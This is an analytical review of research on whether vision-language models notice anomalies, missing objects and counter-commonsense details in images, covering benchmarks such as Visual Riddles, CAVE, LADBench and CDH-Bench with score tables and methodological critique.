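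People also leave out what everyone knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) calls this reporting bias, and found that writers are less likely to give the colour of an object that has one typical colour than of an object that comes in several. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana". *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) looked for the same bias in 2.33 billion English captions from LAION, a collection of web images used to train vision-language models, and found examples of it. Models therefore learn from many captions in which people remark on the unusual, and a model that imitated those captions well should mention the ham.

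People also remark on things that are missing. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, 2016) studied descriptions containing words such as "no" and "without", and found that people often use them when a picture does not match their expectations. A describer might write that a cyclist has no helmet. But such remarks are rare. A follow-up, *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), found explicit negations in only 11 Dutch and 20 German descriptions.

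The follow-up also shows that what counts as unusual depends on who is describing the image. Annotators of one English-language collection wrote "asian" or "black" far more often than "white", while Japanese crowdworkers often labelled people in another collection "foreign". According to the follow-up, crowdworkers also feel pressure to find something worth mentioning, because a client may reject a description that is too general. Paid descriptions may therefore overstate how often people would mention an oddity in ordinary life.

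People do not always perceive an odd scene correctly either. In *What you see is what you expect*, Greene, Botros and colleagues (2015) compared improbable real scenes, such as an underwater press conference, with similar but common ones, and concluded that prior experience helps people understand a scene quickly. A review, *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*, reports that people find atypical scenes harder to describe after a brief look. These effects should matter less when people can look for as long as they like. None of this research measures how often people mention a planted oddity in a neutral description, which is the figure a benchmark most needs.

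### What models leave out and what they put in

The 2023 WHOOPS! captioning experiment is still the closest thing to a direct test of models. In it, annotators accepted only half of BLIP2's captions for weird pictures. Newer studies of free description use ordinary pictures, but they measure which details models mention.

Wen and colleagues took 307 photographs and made 1,306 edited copies, each with one object removed. They collected about ten descriptions of every picture from a pool of 227 people, and five from each of 19 models. To measure an object's importance, they converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how far the meaning shifted when the object was removed. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57 to 65%. The models' descriptions depended more than the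 human ones on objects that were large, central or high in contrast.

In one scene the decisive object is a fishing rod, though a white bird takes up far more of the picture. After the editors removed the rod, people stopped mentioning fishing equipment and described "a bunch of trash". Models often inferred the rod from the things around it, or described it as if it were still there. All 19 models disagreed with people about which object mattered most in this scene. Tests that use small anomalies can therefore mislead, because a model may leave out an odd detail near the edge of a picture because it is small, and would have left out an ordinary object there too.

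Madinei and colleagues used the same collection to study a different problem, in which models add something the picture lacks. They selected the 664 pictures with nobody in them and counted the captions that mention a person. 12.5% of human-written captions did, compared with 48.8% of captions from 22 open models. These captions show models putting an expected element in place of what is visible, even though a kitchen without a cook is not an anomaly. The models mentioned absent people far more often when the scene contained tableware, tools or devices than when it contained animals or plants, while the human rate did not depend on the objects.

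The request for a "best guess" may have encouraged this. "Someone is preparing dinner" is a fair guess about a kitchen with chopped vegetables on the counter. Madinei and colleagues think the models were usually inferring an action from the objects, not describing an imagined figure. But people had the same instructions, so the wording alone cannot explain a fourfold difference. The choice of pictures also matters. On 400 photographs from another collection, none of which showed people, the models' average rate was only 13.1%.

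Models were less likely to choose captions that mentioned people who weren't in the picture. Madinei and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of captions for pictures without people, one written by a person and one by a model. The odds that a judge would choose the model's caption were about a third as high when it alone mentioned someone as when neither caption did. When eight models were given the same choice, the drop was even larger.

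The researchers then trained all 22 models on 5,844 pairs of captions that models had ranked. Among the 14 models that had not helped produce the pairs, the share of captions mentioning a person who wasn't in the image fell from 46.4% to 10.4%. Across all 22, mentions of visible people fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The training left the image encoders unchanged, so they must already have supplied enough information to tell an empty room from an occupied one. The training changed how the language decoder turned that information into a description.

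Models also leave out things they can report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and gave them to four models. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". Two Claude models mentioned the star in about half their answers to the counting task. Shin compares this to an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla.

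One objection is that a model that ignores a star while counting ribs is only following instructions. Shin replies that people miss the gorilla because their instructions also direct them to something else. This supports comparing the model's behaviour with people's, but it does not show whether GPT-4o registered the star while counting. The set was also small. Its 12 source images included two duplicates and two that were not chest radiographs, although the contrast held after Shin excluded these. More importantly for unprompted noticing, one request narrows the task to ribs and the other asks for surprises, so the experiment does not show what the models would write in reply to "Describe this image".

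*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) similarly found that models often don't mention when a seemingly reasonable instruction conflicts with the picture. The strongest closed models pointed out fewer than 40% of the conflicts, and most open models pointed out fewer than 20%. It concludes that strong models often detect the problem without mentioning it.

A model may also leave an oddity out of its description because it fails to recognise the object, for example by taking a ham for a laptop bag. Merlo and colleagues marked a region of each picture and asked models to name the object inside it. Accuracy was about 80% for the original objects, 50% for replacements that suited the scene and 40% for replacements that did not. The clash with the scene therefore accounted for only about 10 points of the drop. The rest may be because some replacements were harder to name under a strict scoring rule that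 rejected "bus" for a car. When the researchers hid the surroundings behind visual noise, however, the models got better at naming the objects that fitted worst, which suggests that the scene had been misleading them.

### Visual Riddles: a clue that the question does not name

A riddle falls between a free description and a pointed question, because the model is told what to explain but not which detail explains it. *Visual Riddles* (Bitton-Guetta, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 riddles, each with a generated picture and a question. In one picture a person scratches their arm, and the question is why. The clue is a mosquito on the nightstand. Another question is about the probable sex of a cat, and the clue is its calico fur, since calico cats are almost always female.

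Neither clue is an anomaly, since mosquitoes do land on nightstands and there is nothing odd about a calico cat. To solve these riddles, a model has to pick out the relevant detail and connect it with something it knows, but it does not have to override an expectation about what the picture contains. Over a third of the riddles concern cultural principles or social norms, and only 2.5% concern physical principles. A wrong answer to a riddle is therefore weak evidence of a strong language prior, even though both riddles and weird pictures can depend on one small detail.

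Seven designers made the riddles with image generators, and at least three colleagues reviewed each one to make sure people could solve it. At least one of the tested models also had to fail each riddle. This rule lowers the models' scores somewhat, but probably not by much for the better ones, because the weaker models failed most riddles anyway. The designers added a hint that points to the clue ("Look at the colors of the fur") and, where a riddle needed special knowledge, a web page with the relevant facts, called an "attribution".

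In the main test, people and models wrote free answers, and three annotators compared them with the designer's answer. People were right 82% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 40%. The comparison slightly favors people, because they could use search engines and Google Lens, for example to identify an unfamiliar parrot. The researchers also made a multiple-choice version with five options, one of which was "cannot determine". They took most of the other wrong options from mistakes that models and people had made in the main test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each condition, with a dash where there is no result.

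| | Free answer, rated by people | Free answer, rated by model judge | With hint, model judge | With attribution, model judge | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with hint | Multiple choice with attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82 | 78 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 53 | 62 | 29 | 38 | 66 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 34 | 38 | 61 | 25 | 45 | 69 | 82 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 30 | 34 | 47 | – | 41 | 62 | – |
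| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 15 | 21 | 16 | – | 24 | 30 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13 | 19 | 30 | – | 17 | 29 | – |
| InstructBLIP | 13 | 20 | 28 | – | – | – | – |

The model judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given the correct answer, it agreed with human ratings 87% of the time in a test that excluded its own answers. Without the correct answer, it agreed only 52% of the time, which is close to chance because the researchers had tried to include equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When it rated its own answers, it accepted 53%, while people accepted 40%, the largest gap in the table. It also accepted more of the other models' answers than people did, by 4 to 7 points, and slightly fewer of the human answers. The measured effect of hints is therefore easier to trust for GPT-4 than for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

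### What a hint repairs

If a hint turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model could make out the clue and knew enough to use it, but had not connected it with the question. If the hint doesn't help, the model may be unable to make out the clue, or may lack the knowledge or reasoning to use it. Hints raised GPT-4's score on free answers from 38% to 61%, closing more than half of the gap with people, who scored 78% with the same judge and no hints. In multiple choice, hints raised the scores of the three strongest models by 21 to 28 points. Evidently, a large part of the problem was that the models didn't look at the right detail.

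But it was probably a smaller part than these gains suggest. "Look at the colors of the fur" directs the model to the right place but also reveals that colour is relevant to a cat's sex, which is half of the reasoning. In the multiple-choice version, a hint could also help a model rule out options without using the picture. Running the test with hints but no pictures would show how much hints help in this way. Looking in the wrong place is not a good explanation for the 39% of riddles that GPT-4 got wrong even with a hint.

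Captions also help separate the two problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 40% of the riddles from the pictures, but only 23% when it first wrote a caption and then answered from that alone. This comparison comes close to measuring unprompted noticing, because the caption often left out or blurred a clue that the model could use when it had both the question and the picture. With an oracle caption the score rose to 50%, still far below the human 82%. Even with a good description of the scene, Gemini often failed at the reasoning or lacked the facts it needed.

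When given an attribution, the full text of a web page containing the relevant facts, GPT-4 rose from 45% to 82% in multiple choice but fell from 38% to 25% on free answers. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble filtering out irrelevant text. In multiple choice, a model can search the page for support for one of the five options, so the 82% is not evidence that GPT-4 had learned to find the clues. For example, if the page says that calico cats are almost exclusively female, a model can safely choose "female" without looking at the fur.

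A smaller experiment tested more directly whether models could see the clues. The researchers altered the clue in 72 pictures so that the original answer became wrong, then asked models whether that answer was correct for each version. The answers, written by the riddles' designers, mention the clue, so the models did not have to find it themselves. GPT-4 accepted the answer for 68% of the original pictures and 15% of the altered ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 74% and 14%. LLaVA-1.6-34B accepted it for 93% of the originals and still accepted it for 53% of the altered pictures. On these pictures, at least, GPT-4 could usually verify a clue that had been pointed out to it, although it solved only a third of all the riddles by itself.

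As models improve, their errors may come less from misreading the picture and more from faulty reasoning. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, measured how much models improved when given verified information about the picture. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model gained up to 42 points, but GPT-4o gained only a few, so reasoning was the larger obstacle for GPT-4o. On the puzzles with natural images, GPT-4o scored 54% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67%.

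Scores for current models on Visual Riddles itself are harder to find. The *Visual Riddles* entry in AIMS, a Stanford database of benchmark results, marks the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning that models can still improve on it. But the entry covers only eight systems. The 2024 paper also tested eight, made up of six models and two combinations of captions with a language model, so the label probably describes the models of that year.

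## Real photographs: whether models find the fault when told to look

WHOOPS! and Visual Riddles both use generated pictures, which can contain flaws that nobody planted, as GPT-4o's answers on WHOOPS! showed. Tan, Ming and colleagues (2026) observe in *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* that many generated images have such flaws, including unrealistic arrangements of objects and violations of physical laws. The planted oddities are also staged. In a photograph of a real office or building site, the fault may be small and off to one side, among other things that look unusual but are normal.

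### What CAVE contains

To build *CAVE*, Bhagwatkar and colleagues downloaded the top 1,000 posts from each of four Reddit forums: r/mildlyinfuriating, r/mildlyconfusing, r/ocdtriggers and r/OSHA (named after the US workplace safety agency). They removed unclear or unrealistic images and those with circles or text drawn on them. Five crowdworkers then said what, if anything, was wrong with each picture, and experts merged their answers. *CAVE* contains 361 photographs and screenshots, 309 with at least one anomaly and 52 normal. It has 334 anomalies in total, and the median one takes up 16% of its picture.

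Three people rated each anomaly from 1 to 5 for severity (whether it calls for action), surprise, and complexity (how hard it is to notice). They rated most anomalies easy to notice. They agreed fairly well about severity (rank correlation 0.65) but much less about surprise (0.34).

The benchmark has four main tasks. Given a photograph of a birthday cake whose candles show a person's age as 292, a model has to describe the anomaly by reporting the impossible age, locate it by drawing a box around the candles, and explain why 292 cannot be right. The fourth task, justification, asks how the anomaly might have come about. The human answer was that someone had exaggerated the age as a joke. GPT-4o suggested that the candles were in the wrong order and should have read 29 or 92.

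### How the search is scored

In the description task, the prompt defines "anomaly" and asks the model to list any it can see, rather than to describe the image freely. The model may return an empty list. GPT-4o then judges whether each reported anomaly matches one on the human list.

Suppose ten photographs contain ten anomalies, and a model reports eight, of which five match. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real anomalies that it finds. F1 combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

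precision = 5 / 8 = 62.5%

recall = 5 / 10 = 50%

F1 = (2 × 62.5 × 50) / (62.5 + 50) ≈ 55.6%

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had the best F1 score, 51.2. It found 50% of the listed anomalies (recall), and 52.4% of the anomalies it reported were on the list (precision). OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 46.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.3, while five open models scored between 24.9 and 36.7. GPT-4o also had the best score with any prompt, 56.6, when the prompt led it through several steps of reasoning.

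A person would probably not score 100 either, because the crowdworkers often listed different anomalies for the same picture. Still, 51.2 is far below the 85 or so that GPT-4o reached on WHOOPS!.

### Models can explain faults that they do not find

All eight models did well when the researchers gave them the human description of an anomaly and asked why it was anomalous. The judge accepted from 80.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 91.0% (o1) of their explanations. GPT-4o found half of the anomalies on its own but could explain 88% of them when given the descriptions.

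Not knowing what is normal accounts for few of the anomalies the models missed. A model without that knowledge should also have failed to explain the anomaly, but on average the models explained 81% of the anomalies they had missed, against 84% of those they had found. Similarly, in WHOOPS!, GPT-3 explained about twice as many pictures from oracle captions as from BLIP2's.

However, the explanation task is much easier. A description such as "The label on the water bottle is positioned upside down" leaves little to explain, and a model could answer without looking at the photograph. (The prompt printed in the paper has a slot for "Anomaly description and explanation", which would have given the answer away, but the main text says that the models received only the description.) The 80 to 91% result is evidence that the models had the relevant common sense, but it does not show whether they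 could see the fault once someone had pointed it out.

The location task might have settled that, but its result is hard to interpret. The researchers told GPT-4o what the anomaly was and asked for the coordinates of a box around it. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the human one by the total area the two covered. Only 21.7% of GPT-4o's boxes scored at least 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match. But a model that sees an upside-down label may still be bad at writing down pixel coordinates.

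### False alarms

Bhagwatkar and colleagues sorted 86 of GPT-4o's false alarms by hand. In 44% the model had misperceived the picture, in 49% it had reasoned badly about something it saw correctly, and in the rest it had done both. One photograph shows a lift panel with no button for floor 2. Instead of the missing button, a Qwen model reported as the fault the star next to the button for floor 1, a common way to mark the ground floor. In a photograph of rows of chairs with one missing near the back, GPT-4o reported a gap in the bottom row, where there was none.

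The paper attributes the misperceptions partly to language priors. Such priors could plausibly explain a missed fault, but they do not explain an invented gap in a row of chairs very well, because they would lead a model to expect a complete row. The request to look for anomalies is a more likely cause of the invented gap.

Another benchmark, *LADBench* (Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2026), varied the request directly. It showed seven models about 1,000 generated pictures with faults, such as a mailbox in the middle of a road, and 100 ordinary photographs from a phone. The models first received each picture with no text. In a second test, the prompt was "There is something wrong with this image. Can you detect it?" In a third test, used for the ordinary photographs, the prompt suggested that there might be an anomaly and told the model to look closely. The table gives percentages.

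| Model | Faulty pictures: fault found with no text | Ordinary photos: no false alarm, no text | No false alarm, told something is wrong | No false alarm, told to look closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 97 | 20 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 99 | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 45 | 100 | 10 | 99 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35 | 99 | 15 | 49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29 | 100 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27 | 100 | 2 | 49 |
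| Llama 3.2 11B | 4 | 93 | 34 | 64 |

GPT-5 invented a fault in 90 of the 100 ordinary photographs when told that one existed, but in only 1 of the 100 when told to look closely. In the first case, it was mostly going along with a false statement. *CAVE*'s prompt is much milder because it allows for an empty list, so the false alarms there are harder to attribute to compliance.

The second column is also relevant to whether models notice faults unprompted. Given only a picture, the best of these models mentioned the fault about half the time. When told that something was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60% of the faults it had missed. But the near-perfect scores on ordinary photographs without text are easy to get, because a model that simply describes a landscape reports no fault.

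High recall can hide this problem. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to label generated scenes as anomalous, hazardous, both or neither, with equal numbers of each. With step-by-step prompting, Gemini 3 Flash caught 82% of the anomalous scenes, but its precision was only 59%. Half of the scenes were anomalous, so these figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 57% of the rest. Its F1 was 0.69, while a model that called every scene anomalous would have scored 0.67. Some of the false alarms were probably dangerous scenes that the model took to be strange as well. Models also often treated harmless oddities as dangerous.

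### Which faults are hardest to find

*CAVE* sorts anomalies into five kinds. The first covers both objects that should not be there and missing objects. The examples below come from the *Dataset Card for CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025), and the scores are averages over all eight models and six prompts.

| Kind of anomaly | Example | F1 for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A "KEEP RIGHT" sign with an arrow pointing left | 56.3 |
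| Object present | A black bear in an industrial building | 53.0 |
| Attribute | A snack packet opened from the wrong side | 37.1 |
| Spatial relation | Furniture blocking an emergency button | 33.2 |
| Breach of uniformity | One tile with a different orientation | 28.9 |
| Object absent | A person using a cutter without protective gear | 28.2 |

Missing objects were the hardest faults for models to find, although they were the easiest to explain. A model that can explain why a worker needs goggles may still fail to mention that the worker has none. The kettles without spouts in the test by Luo and colleagues caused similar trouble, even though the question in that test named the missing part. Nothing in the picture draws attention to a missing object, so a model has to work out what should be there and then check for it.

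Breaches of uniformity were nearly as hard, although people rated them as easy to notice. Here the expectation comes from the picture (all the other tiles point one way), so knowledge of the world hardly matters, and models probably struggle with fine visual comparison. Results on industrial photographs suggest the same difficulty. *OddGridBench* (2026) gave models sets of product photographs in which none, one or two items were faulty and asked for all the faulty ones. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model gave exactly the right list for 47% of the sets from one collection and 40% from another.

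GPT-4o generally did better on anomalies that people found surprising and easy to spot. The paper is inconsistent about severity. According to its main text, models found severe anomalies more often, but according to an appendix caption, their performance dropped on them.

### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried five alternatives to the plain prompt. The most reliable was to have a model reason step by step three times and keep only the anomalies that appeared in at least two of the answers. This raised the average F1 from 37.4 to 43.1. On average, each model found 145 anomalies, up from 120, and gave 142 false alarms, down from 191. A single round of step-by-step reasoning raised the average F1 to 40.9.

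Another method, set-of-marks, uses a separate program to draw numbered boxes around the objects in the picture. It raised the score of the open model LLaVA-OneVision by 16 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 10.5. The program sometimes labelled objects wrongly, and GPT-4o relied on the wrong labels. In one case it reported a car on the roof of a house, when the car was parked on the blue lines between two disabled bays.

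Multi-step reasoning, which gave the top score of 56.6, improved GPT-4o's judgment of what it saw more than its perception. Among its false alarms, the share due to misperception rose from 44% to 68%, while the share due to bad reasoning fell from 49% to 32%.

Small differences between prompts may not mean much. The anomalies found and missed should add up to 334 for every prompt, but the published averages add up to 339 for the plain prompt and about 387 for the others. The excess of 53 for the other prompts is close to the number of normal photographs, so the scoring may have counted normal photographs for those prompts but not for the plain one.

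### A small sample and older models

GPT-4o's recall, measured on 334 anomalies, has a standard error of nearly 3 points from chance alone. The judge adds some noise, since it matched human labels on only 90% of 50 pairs. It does not seem to have favoured its own model, since GPT-4o's scores stayed the same or rose by up to 2.5 points on most prompts when Claude 3.5 judged instead.

The choice of forums matters more, because popular posts on r/mildlyinfuriating show what amuses or annoys Reddit users, which is not a fair sample of the faults a camera in a factory or home would record. The researchers identified four anomalies that are odd only by Western norms, and GPT-4o flagged all four. The posts are also public, so a model may have been trained on some of the photographs along with comments that identify the fault. Real photographs like these also rarely come with a matched ordinary image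 for comparison.

Each of the eight models either dates from 2024 or earlier or has a newer version, and the dataset card still lists GPT-4o's 57% as the best result. Scores for newer models come from other sets of real photographs. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in ordinary photographs and changed the object in each question but kept the photograph. "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became a question about a vehicle, which was present but less expected on a baseball field. Other new questions named an object that the scene suggested but did not contain. GPT-5's F1 fell from 100 to about 61, and three open models fell from at least 96 to about 58. Guessing would score about 50.

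Li and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between object and scene caused the drop, since the photographs were identical. But the objects differed, and a vehicle at the edge of a field may take up less of the picture than a bat in a player's hands. Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions on 1,000 photographs. For questions about an object that is present, they chose from the smaller half of the objects in the photograph. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on this benchmark and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 79.6. Expectation and object size probably each explain part of the drop.

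### Faults of geometry

In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) tested a kind of fault that, unlike an upside-down label or a bear in a factory, depends on almost no knowledge of the objects shown. They started with three views of the same motionless room. They erased one object, such as a chair, from the second view and filled the hole with background. Then they pasted in the same chair as it appears in the third view, which was taken from a different camera position. The chair itself looks normal, but its angle doesn't match the rest of the room.

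A model receives the first view, with up to 26 objects marked by letters, and the altered second view, and must identify the object that does not fit. The main set has 615 pairs, all photorealistic computer renderings rather than photographs. People were right 84.8% of the time, and random guessing would score 7.9%. GPT-5 was the best model at 34.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29.4% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL at 27.6%. GPT-4o scored 19.0%.

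Even these scores overstate how well the models find the fault. When the researchers showed the second view unaltered, with no fault to find, GPT-5 still chose the object they would have altered 13.7% of the time, and Qwen3-VL did so 22.0% of the time. The models evidently tend to choose the same kind of object the researchers did. The fault therefore added about 20 points to GPT-5's score and fewer than 6 to Qwen3-VL's.

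The researchers also checked whether models were detecting traces of the editing. They erased an object and pasted the same view of it back, which leaves editing traces but no fault. GPT-5 picked that object 15.1% of the time, hardly more often than when the image was unedited.

Scores were higher on real scenes. The researchers made 39,000 pairs from video of places such as parks and shopping malls, and GPT-5 scored 52.4% on a sample of 6,000, where guessing would score 18.4%. They suggest that having fewer objects per scene made the task easier, but this cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-5 scored only 37.0% on the rendered pairs with ten objects or fewer. Software had to outline the objects in the real scenes, so rougher cut-outs may have made some pasted objects easier to spot.

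Language priors are a poor explanation for these failures, because nothing learned from text makes one chair in a room a more likely answer than another. The errors also look different from those on altered counting pictures, where GPT-5's wrong answers were nearly all the usual number. Here the models tended to fail on the same pairs but rarely chose the same wrong object. For example, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL gave different wrong letters for a lounge scene on the web page for *Multimodal Large Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*. A model can thus miss a fault that is plain to people even when no expectation overrides the visual evidence. Some of the misses in *CAVE*, especially those about position and pattern, may be of this type.

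More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5 scored 34.2% at its lowest reasoning setting and 30.2% at its highest. The difference is small for 615 pairs, but it is consistent with *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues tested sixteen models on thirteen spatial benchmarks for that paper and found that step-by-step prompting consistently lowered performance. But in *CAVE* such prompting helped most models, probably because many of its anomalies depend on judging what is normal.

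Training on the task had a much larger effect. Khangaonkar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on their generated pairs, and its accuracy on rooms it had not seen rose from 24.7% to 69.2%. They take this as evidence that the model learned a general notion of spatial consistency. It may also have learned to recognise traces of cutting and pasting, which the untrained models had not used. On three other tests of spatial understanding, where such traces could not help, it gained only about 1.5 to 2.5 points.

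## Matched pairs: whether models answer from the image or from common sense

The chair pasted in at the wrong angle shows that a model can fail on an odd picture even when no prior favors a wrong answer. To find out how much a prior contributes to an error, researchers ask the model the same question about an odd picture and a matched ordinary one. In CDH-Bench, for example, one picture shows a chicken with six wings and its partner shows a similar chicken with two. Both come with the question "How many wings does this chicken have?" and the same four options, but the correct answers differ.

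The table gives the scores that four imaginary models would get on a four-option test of this kind.

| Imaginary model | Ordinary images | Odd images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every picture correctly | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ignores the picture and answers from its prior | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Reads 60% of the pictures and uses its prior for the rest | 100% | 60% | 40 |

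A weak model loses points on both the ordinary and the counter-commonsense pictures, so its drop can be small. A drop of 40 points in the last row means that the model fell back on its prior for 40% of the pictures. The drop does not show whether the model failed to see the detail or saw it and reported the usual number anyway.

### Earlier benchmarks

Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *ROME*, matched the questions instead of the pictures. They took objects with one dominant colour, shape or material from a dataset of visual common sense, replaced that feature with its rarest alternative for the object, and had the image generator DALL-E 2 draw the result, such as a blue tire. They made the pictures of objects with odd sizes or positions one at a time, including a goldfish beside an empty bowl. The full set has 1,563 pictures. A model shown a black clementine must answer separately whether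 the clementine is orange and whether it is black. It gets credit only for answering "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so a model that always answers "yes" gets no credit.

Most of the six models tested could recognise the objects but did poorly on the odd attributes and positions. They also often gave contradictory answers about what is normal, such as an object's usual colour. A model with such inconsistent knowledge may fail on the black clementine for reasons that have little to do with a strong prior that clementines are orange.

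*PhD* (2024) tested ten open models and GPT-4o on 750 counter-commonsense images and 14,648 everyday ones. The everyday images show different scenes, so a gap between the two scores could come from the scenes as well as from the counter-commonsense content. *HallusionBench*, also from 2024, combined counterfactual images with visual illusions.

ViLP, the benchmark in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, comes closer to a matched design. Its 300 questions yield 300 items whose answers fit the prior and 600 whose answers contradict it. A model that received no visual content still answered 92.33% of the prior-consistent items correctly, so a model can score well on ordinary pictures without using the image. This weakens the argument of Chen and colleagues that if a model succeeds on the ordinary picture and fails on the odd one, its prior has most likely overridden the visual information.

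### Checking knowledge, perception and commonsense bias first

Lee and colleagues run these three checks on each of VLind-Bench's 302 scenarios, such as the Statue of Liberty with a sword, before they score the language prior. At every stage, the model judges one true statement and one false one, and passes only if it gets both right. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time, and a model that always answers "true" would never pass.

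The most useful check tests for commonsense bias, a reluctance to assert anything that contradicts common sense. If a model rejects the sword even when the accompanying text mentions it, the reason cannot be a failure to recognize it in the image. Lee and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks, including WHOOPS!, ROME and HallusionBench, cannot be used to distinguish this reluctance from a failure to use the image. The table gives some of their results in percent.

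| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Commonsense bias | Language prior, after the checks | Language prior, without the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4V | 90.1 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9 | 92.1 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6 | 73.5 | 28.2 | 14.6 | 21.0 |

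The largest LLaVA model had the relevant knowledge in 94% of scenarios, but in about a quarter of those its answer did not reflect the odd fact even when the text stated it. Without the checks, these cases would all have counted as failures to use the picture.

The two weakest models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, have almost the same raw score, about 21%, but very different scores after the checks. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the checks add information. The comparison is shaky, however, because the final scores come from small and partly different sets of scenarios. LLaVA-1.5 passed the knowledge check on 181 scenarios and the commonsense-bias check on only 74 of those, and InstructBLIP passed both checks on 50.

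GPT-4o scored 89.8% with a warning that the picture may be odd, since the prompt for the final stage includes the instruction to "forget real-world common sense". Even with that warning, it scored only 61% on scenarios about weight, against 100% on those about location. Weight is hard to show in a picture, so the images may have caused some of these failures.

### CDH-Bench: 300 matched pairs

CDH-Bench, from March 2026, has 100 pairs each on counts, relations and attributes. The odd pictures include six-fingered hands, mice hunting cats and blue bananas. Chen and colleagues had image generators draw both versions of each scene, keeping the viewpoint, background and style as similar as possible. People checked that the oddity was clear and central and that nothing else looked wrong.

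A model sees one picture at a time and answers a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question about it. The yes/no question names both possibilities, as in "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?" The multiple-choice question offers the correct answer for the odd picture, the correct answer for the ordinary one, and two other options. With 600 pictures, each model gives 1,200 answers.

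Chen and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy, the drop as a share of ordinary accuracy, and the share of errors on odd pictures that match common sense. GPT-5.4's multiple-choice answers give:

drop = 94.65 − 58.86 = 35.79 points

relative drop = 35.79 / 94.65 ≈ 37.8%

commonsense share of errors = 90 / 123 ≈ 73.2%

The relative drop allows a fairer comparison between models that start from different levels. Each question has three wrong options, so if errors were spread evenly among them, the commonsense share would be a third. GPT-5.4's share of 73% is therefore strong evidence that the prior influenced its choices. The table gives the results for all eight models in the main comparison, in percent or percentage points.

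| Model | Yes/no: ordinary | Yes/no: odd | Drop | Multiple choice: ordinary | Multiple choice: odd | Drop | Commonsense share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 90.3 | −2.7 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 7.3 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.3 | 83.7 | 7.7 | 94.3 | 71.7 | 22.7 | 72 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 15.0 | 91.7 | 64.7 | 27.0 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.0 | 75.9 | 18.1 | 95.6 | 74.4 | 21.2 | 82 |
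| Kimi K2.5 | 93.3 | 75.7 | 17.7 | 94.0 | 64.7 | 29.3 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3 | 72.0 | 16.3 | 87.3 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.3 | 64.0 | 29.3 | 94.3 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3 | 63.7 | 29.7 | 94.7 | 58.9 | 35.8 | 73 |

The average drop was 16.4 points in the yes/no form and 25.7 in multiple choice. (The paper's text gives 25.20 for multiple choice, but the eight published drops average 25.70.) Chen and colleagues think multiple choice is harder because the model must choose directly between the correct answer and a plausible commonsense one. But the yes/no questions name both possibilities too. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, since a blind guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time with four options. On ordinary pictures, a model that cannot make out the answer can rely on common sense instead, so the lower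 chance of guessing correctly reduces its score only on the counter-commonsense pictures.

The paper concludes that counting is the most persistent source of the drop, especially in multiple choice, but the published figures only partly support this. Averaged over the eight models, multiple-choice accuracy on odd pictures was lowest for counts, at 62%, compared with 65% for attributes and 74% for relations. The average drop, however, was larger for attributes (28.8 points) than for counts (26.4), because the models also did worse on counts than on attributes in the ordinary pictures.

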